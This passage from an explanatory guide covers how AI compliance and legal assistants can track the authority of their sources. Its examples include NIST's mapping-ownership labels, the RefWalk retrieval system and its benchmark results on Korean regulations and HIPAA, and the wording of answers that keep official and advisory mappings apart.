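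Even a normative "shall" in a standard binds only firms that choose to conform or are required to by law or contract. The law firm Freshfields contrasts the AI Act, which is binding, with ISO 42001, a non-binding international standard for managing AI.

A text's legal status can also change while its wording stays the same. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a draft from two European standards bodies, contains a clause on record-keeping and a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard. If the bodies adopt it and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, systems that conform to it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

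Commentary can look more authoritative than it is because its title often names the law. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that ordinary system logs are not enough for compliance when people and high-risk AI systems work together. A search for "AI Act Article 12" will probably rank it highly, but it is a scholarly argument and not a ruling.

### Who made the mapping

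NIST, the American standards institute, runs a public catalogue of mappings between its own publications and other documents. Keller, Quinn and colleagues (2024) explain in *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* that every mapping has a NIST publication at one end. The document at the other end, called the Reference Document, may come from anyone.

The catalogue labels a mapping "Owner" if its author also owns the Reference Document, and "Bilateral" if NIST owns the Reference Document and either made the mapping or validated it. For "unilateral" mappings, NIST has checked the format and invited public comments but has not validated the claimed links.

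| Author of the mapping | Owner of the Reference Document | Labels | Has NIST made or validated the links? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | NIST | Owner, bilateral | Yes |
| A third party, in agreement with NIST | NIST | Non-owner, bilateral | Yes |
| A third party | The same third party | Owner, unilateral | No |
| A third party | Another third party | Non-owner, unilateral | No |

A mapping labelled "Owner" therefore doesn't have to come from NIST. An archived 2020 copy of NIST's *Informative Reference Catalog* gives that label to a mapping by HITRUST, a private organisation that linked its own security framework to NIST's. Yet the May 2026 version tells federal civilian agencies to look first for "government-authored mappings (i.e. Owner Authority submissions)". An assistant that took this literally would present HITRUST's mapping as the government's.

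The opposite mistake is also possible. If NIST mapped one of its publications to another body's standard, NIST would count as a non-owner under the definition, even though the mapping would be official. An assistant should therefore store the name of the mapping's author as well as the label.

Acceptance into the catalogue is also easy to misread. In February 2026, P-SSCRM (2026), a project on software supply chain risks, announced that NIST's programme had accepted its mapping to NIST's framework for secure software development. The mapping is official because the project is responsible for one of the two frameworks. But an assistant should say that P-SSCRM made the mapping and NIST lists it, not that NIST maps the two frameworks.

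The catalogue's software can also derive links that nobody has issued. For example, requirement 3.4.1 in one NIST publication links to control CM-8 in another, and CM-8 links to four outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so the software can suggest four links from requirement 3.4.1 to the framework. Keller and colleagues warn that such links are neither verified nor authoritative, even if every step in the chain is labelled "equal". The chained links from CVE to ATT&CK have the same weakness, but these suggestions appear on a NIST website.

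When several mappings cover the same documents, Keller and colleagues generally recommend bilateral mappings over unilateral ones, and owner-produced mappings over the rest. They also prefer mappings that specify the relationship, such as "subset of", to crosswalks, which show only that two items are related. An assistant that reports a crosswalk as proof of equivalence has invented a relationship that the crosswalk doesn't specify.

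### Authority grounding

Sun and colleagues, whose survey of legal AI covers work up to July 2026, propose a general test for legal assistants. They call a claim "authority grounded" if the system can check that its source applies to the question and show that the source supports the claim. Both conditions are necessary because a repealed law may support a claim word for word, and a current law may be irrelevant to it.

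To check whether a source applies, the system needs to record its type, how far it binds the relevant decision-maker, its jurisdiction, its place in the legal hierarchy, and the period when it is valid. For a court decision, the system also needs to record what stage the case had reached and whether the passage was part of the court's reasons or only a remark in passing. When sources conflict, the system should show the conflict instead of silently choosing one.

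The proposal has four parts:

1. Check that each source applies to the question.
2. Link each claim to the passage that supports it.
3. Set rules for when to search again, refer the question to a person, or abstain.
4. Keep a record of how people evaluate, review and update the system.

Sun and colleagues present this framework as a proposal rather than a tested standard. They found evidence about individual components, but none that the whole framework improves legal outcomes. They don't assume that software alone can determine a source's legal effect.

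They do suggest how to test one component. After a law is amended, researchers could compare several ways of filtering sources by date. They would count outdated citations, along with missed evidence, wrong abstentions and the time human reviewers need. The additional measures matter because a filter that rejected every source would prevent every outdated citation.

### Rules that depend on other rules

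A binding passage can still mislead if another passage limits it. *GraphCompliance* (Chung, Ko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an organisation that deletes an audit record after 36 hours. A general rule requires controlled records to be deleted within 24 hours, but an exception excludes "Class R" records, and a definition elsewhere puts audit records in that class. A search that returns only the general rule will make the organisation appear to have broken it.

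*Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) introduces a benchmark for such cases, RegOps-Bench, and a system to handle them, RefWalk. The benchmark contains 12 Korean regulatory documents in five tiers: acts, decrees, ministerial rules, administrative notices and a manual. Seven documents deal with state-funded research and two with tax. The other three are irrelevant but use similar vocabulary, to test whether the search can avoid them.

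Of the 231 questions, 56 come from a funding agency's official FAQ, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the rest from the same material. In one question, a research team with an overseas partner asks whether it needs approval to change its budget, and whether it still needs approval if exchange rates caused the shortfall. The answer is in two articles of an administrative notice, which require prior approval unless the amount changed only because of exchange rates.

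Ordinary software extracted the links between articles from standard legal phrases. For example, "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree" produces a delegation link from an act to a decree. Other link types record citations, definitions, required forms and which article a paragraph belongs to.

RefWalk then answers a question in six steps:

1. A language model summarises the topic and conditions, such as the type of institution, the amount and the timing.
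2. The system prepares three queries: the original question, the summary, and both together.
3. It searches with the combined query and adds articles one link away, following only citations and delegations. These neighbours get a lower weight because they are indirect evidence.
4. A small model ranks the candidates separately for each query. The system takes each candidate's best rank, r, and gives it a score of 1/(60 + r).
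5. The system multiplies the score by 0.7 if the passage comes from the manual.
6. A language model lists its claims under the identifier of the rule that governs them, then writes a final answer.

Ju and Lee describe the lower weight for the manual as a soft tie-break, but their formula makes it much stronger. A manual passage ranked first scores 0.7/61 ≈ 0.0115, about the same as a passage from a higher tier ranked 27th. It can therefore reach the top ten only if fewer than ten higher-tier passages have a best rank of 27 or better. That should rarely happen, since the manual supplies only 40 of the 718 articles. The reported tests do not isolate the effect of this weight. Losing the manual may lower benchmark scores only slightly, because the rules for assembling the reference answers never name it as the controlling document.

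### What the structure adds

The next table shows how many of the necessary articles appeared in the top ten results and for how many questions the search found all of them. The last column comes from a comparison with 100 questions about HIPAA, the American health privacy rules, which have a flatter structure.

| Search method | Necessary articles found, Korean (%) | Questions with all articles, Korean (%) | Necessary rules found, HIPAA (%) |
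|---|---|---|---|
| Standard search with reranking | 57.9 | 39.0 | 94.0 |
| Standard search plus links | 60.6 | 43.3 | 94.0 |
| RefWalk without the topic summary | 61.6 | 43.7 | 100.0 |
| RefWalk without the three queries | 62.5 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| RefWalk | 63.8 | 45.9 | 99.0 |

Following links helped with the Korean documents but made no difference for HIPAA, where standard search already found nearly everything. On the Korean documents, RefWalk found all the necessary articles for 89.6% of the simplest questions but only 10.5% of the hardest (6 of 57). An assistant that answers the other 51 will usually be missing at least one governing rule.

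Some of these misses may not matter. Four practitioners reviewed 60 questions, and for 20% of them at least two reviewers thought the reference answer included unnecessary articles.

Ju and Lee compared citations in RefWalk's format, in which each claim appears under a rule, with citations in ordinary prose followed by a list of sources. The table gives the precision, recall and F1 score of Qwen3.6 35B's citations.

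| Search and format | Precision, Korean (%) | Recall, Korean (%) | F1, Korean (%) | F1, HIPAA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard search, prose | 52.3 | 50.6 | 46.7 | 73.7 |
| RefWalk search, prose | 57.0 | 56.3 | 51.8 | 73.3 |
| RefWalk search, claims under rules | 68.0 | 53.6 | 54.9 | 85.3 |

The format raised precision by 11 points for the Korean rules and accounted for the entire gain on HIPAA. It also made the model cite less. When the researchers supplied the right articles along with some distracting ones, the format raised precision from 82.3% to 85.2% but lowered F1 from 70.3% to 67.4%.

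Even with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, about a third of the citations were wrong with RefWalk. RefWalk raised citation precision from 52.6% with the standard method to 65.7%. Claim precision also rose, from 48.3% to 53.7%, but claim F1 stayed at 41.7%.

The format guarantees only that every listed claim has a rule above it, although Ju and Lee describe each claim as inherently bound to its source. The model can still put a claim under the wrong rule, and the final answer is ordinary prose. These scores also give full credit for citing the right article. When the model had to cite the exact paragraph or item, RefWalk's F1 on the Korean questions fell from 54.9% to 38.1%. The benchmark does not test abstention, because every question has governing articles.

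### Three ways to use standing in a search

RefWalk ranks by tier, which helps when a statute and a manual both answer the question but can fail when only the lower-tier source has the practical detail. For example, the AI Act requires automatic logs, but a developer also needs to know when a system should write an entry. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, reports that a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out three contexts that trigger logging. If passages from the Act fill every available place, the assistant won't receive the draft. A good answer would cite the Act for the duty to log and the draft for the three contexts, and would state that the draft is not yet a requirement.

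*Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) describes EZCollegeApp, which helps students apply to university. It searches official admissions websites first, then FAQs, then community forums, and moves on only if it has found no high-confidence match. Answers carry a badge for each type of source, and those from forums include a note such as "Based on community discussions, not official policy".

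This design is weakest at deciding when to stop searching. An official page can match a question closely without answering it, and the search then ends before it reaches useful guidance. If the official index is missing a page, the assistant may find only a forum post, and the student may conclude that the university has no policy. The tiers can also be too coarse. EZCollegeApp's FAQ tier combines universities' own FAQ pages with entries based on questions that users often ask the chatbot, so the "FAQ" badge doesn't show who wrote the answer. Its developers report that 92% of citations were semantically relevant, but this doesn't show whether searching in tiers helped.

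The remaining option is to retrieve everything and label it. This keeps practical details and conflicts visible, but the labels have to be right and the model has to use them. As the previous section described, some models can identify the more reliable source and still not follow it. Labels also go out of date. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* records a draft that went out for comment in November 2025. Smith (2026), an AI standards specialist, reports that it had reached the final draft stage by June 2026, though it was still not a finished standard.

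No study described here compares the three designs on the same questions. A cautious developer could combine them by searching each tier separately, reserving places for each tier among the retrieved passages, and labelling every passage. Ordinary code, not the model, would then determine which passages can support an official answer. This would need more computation because the model has to process more text, and it would still depend on accurate labels.

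### The fictional Article 12 in a labelled system

In the fictional example, the user asks which control of Standard S the regulator maps to Article 12. A labelled system could store this information about the three documents:

| Source | Issuer | Binding on firms? | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Regulator | Yes | What Article 12 requires |
| Guidance | Regulator | No | How the regulator interprets Article 12, and any mapping published there |
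| Consultant's table | Consultant | No | Only what the consultant suggests |

The question is about the regulator's mapping, so only a current text from the regulator can supply the official answer. The search returns Article 12, some guidance passages and the consultant's row with S-4.2. Because the consultant issued that row, the code allows S-4.2 in `advisory_control` but not in `official_control`.

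Before abstaining, the system searches the regulator's two documents again for "Standard S" and for anything that looks like one of its control numbers. It finds nothing, so it checks both documents in full. When it finds no mapping there either, it sets the status to `not_in_collection` and saves the searches, passages and labels for a reviewer. If the guidance did contain a mapping, the system would report it as official but non-binding.

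The answer to the user could be:

> None of the three documents contains a mapping by the regulator from Article 12 to Standard S. A consultant's table suggests control S-4.2, which covers access logs. If you use S-4.2, I recommend recording it as your company's choice, based on the consultant's suggestion.

The assistant first states that the official answer is missing, so that a hurried reader doesn't mistake S-4.2 for the regulator's choice. The sentence that introduces S-4.2 also names the consultant, so the attribution is kept if someone copies only that sentence into a compliance report. An "unofficial" label at the top of the answer would be easier to lose.

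Other findings need different wording:

| What the system found | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| A requirement in the regulation | "The regulation requires control S-4.6." |
| A mapping in the regulator's guidance | "The regulator's guidance maps Article 12 to S-4.6. The guidance is not binding." |
| A mapping by the publisher of Standard S | "The publisher of Standard S maps S-4.6 to Article 12. The documents searched contain no mapping by the regulator." |
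| A withdrawn mapping | "The regulator used to map Article 12 to S-4.6 but has withdrawn that mapping." |
| A link derived from two other mappings | "Article 12 and S-4.6 are both linked to a third rule. The documents searched contain no direct mapping between them." |

An assistant should be just as careful with a real comparison. GLACIS, a vendor whose product includes event logging, rates the monitoring requirements of ISO 42001 as partly aligned with Article 12 of the AI Act and calls the difference a critical gap. An assistant can pass on this assessment, but it should name GLACIS as the source and say that the company sells a product to fill that gap.
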